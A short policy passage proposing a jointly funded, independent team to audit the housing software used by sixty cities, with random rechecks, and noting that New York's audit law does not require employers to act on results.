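A shared team that tested the housing software for all sixty cities would make more sense. If each city paid $5,000 a year, the team would have an annual budget of $300,000, and the cities could make the supplier's cooperation a condition of buying the product. A regulator or an association of cities would choose the team, so neither the supplier nor any one city could replace it after a bad report. A second team would recheck a random fifth of the first team's results.

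Each privacy manager would then have a much better document and could concentrate on local differences and on how the benefits office responded to the last bad result. The audit would also give the manager's questions some force, as long as cities could expect a penalty for ignoring bad results. New York's law requires an audit but doesn't require the employer to act on the results.
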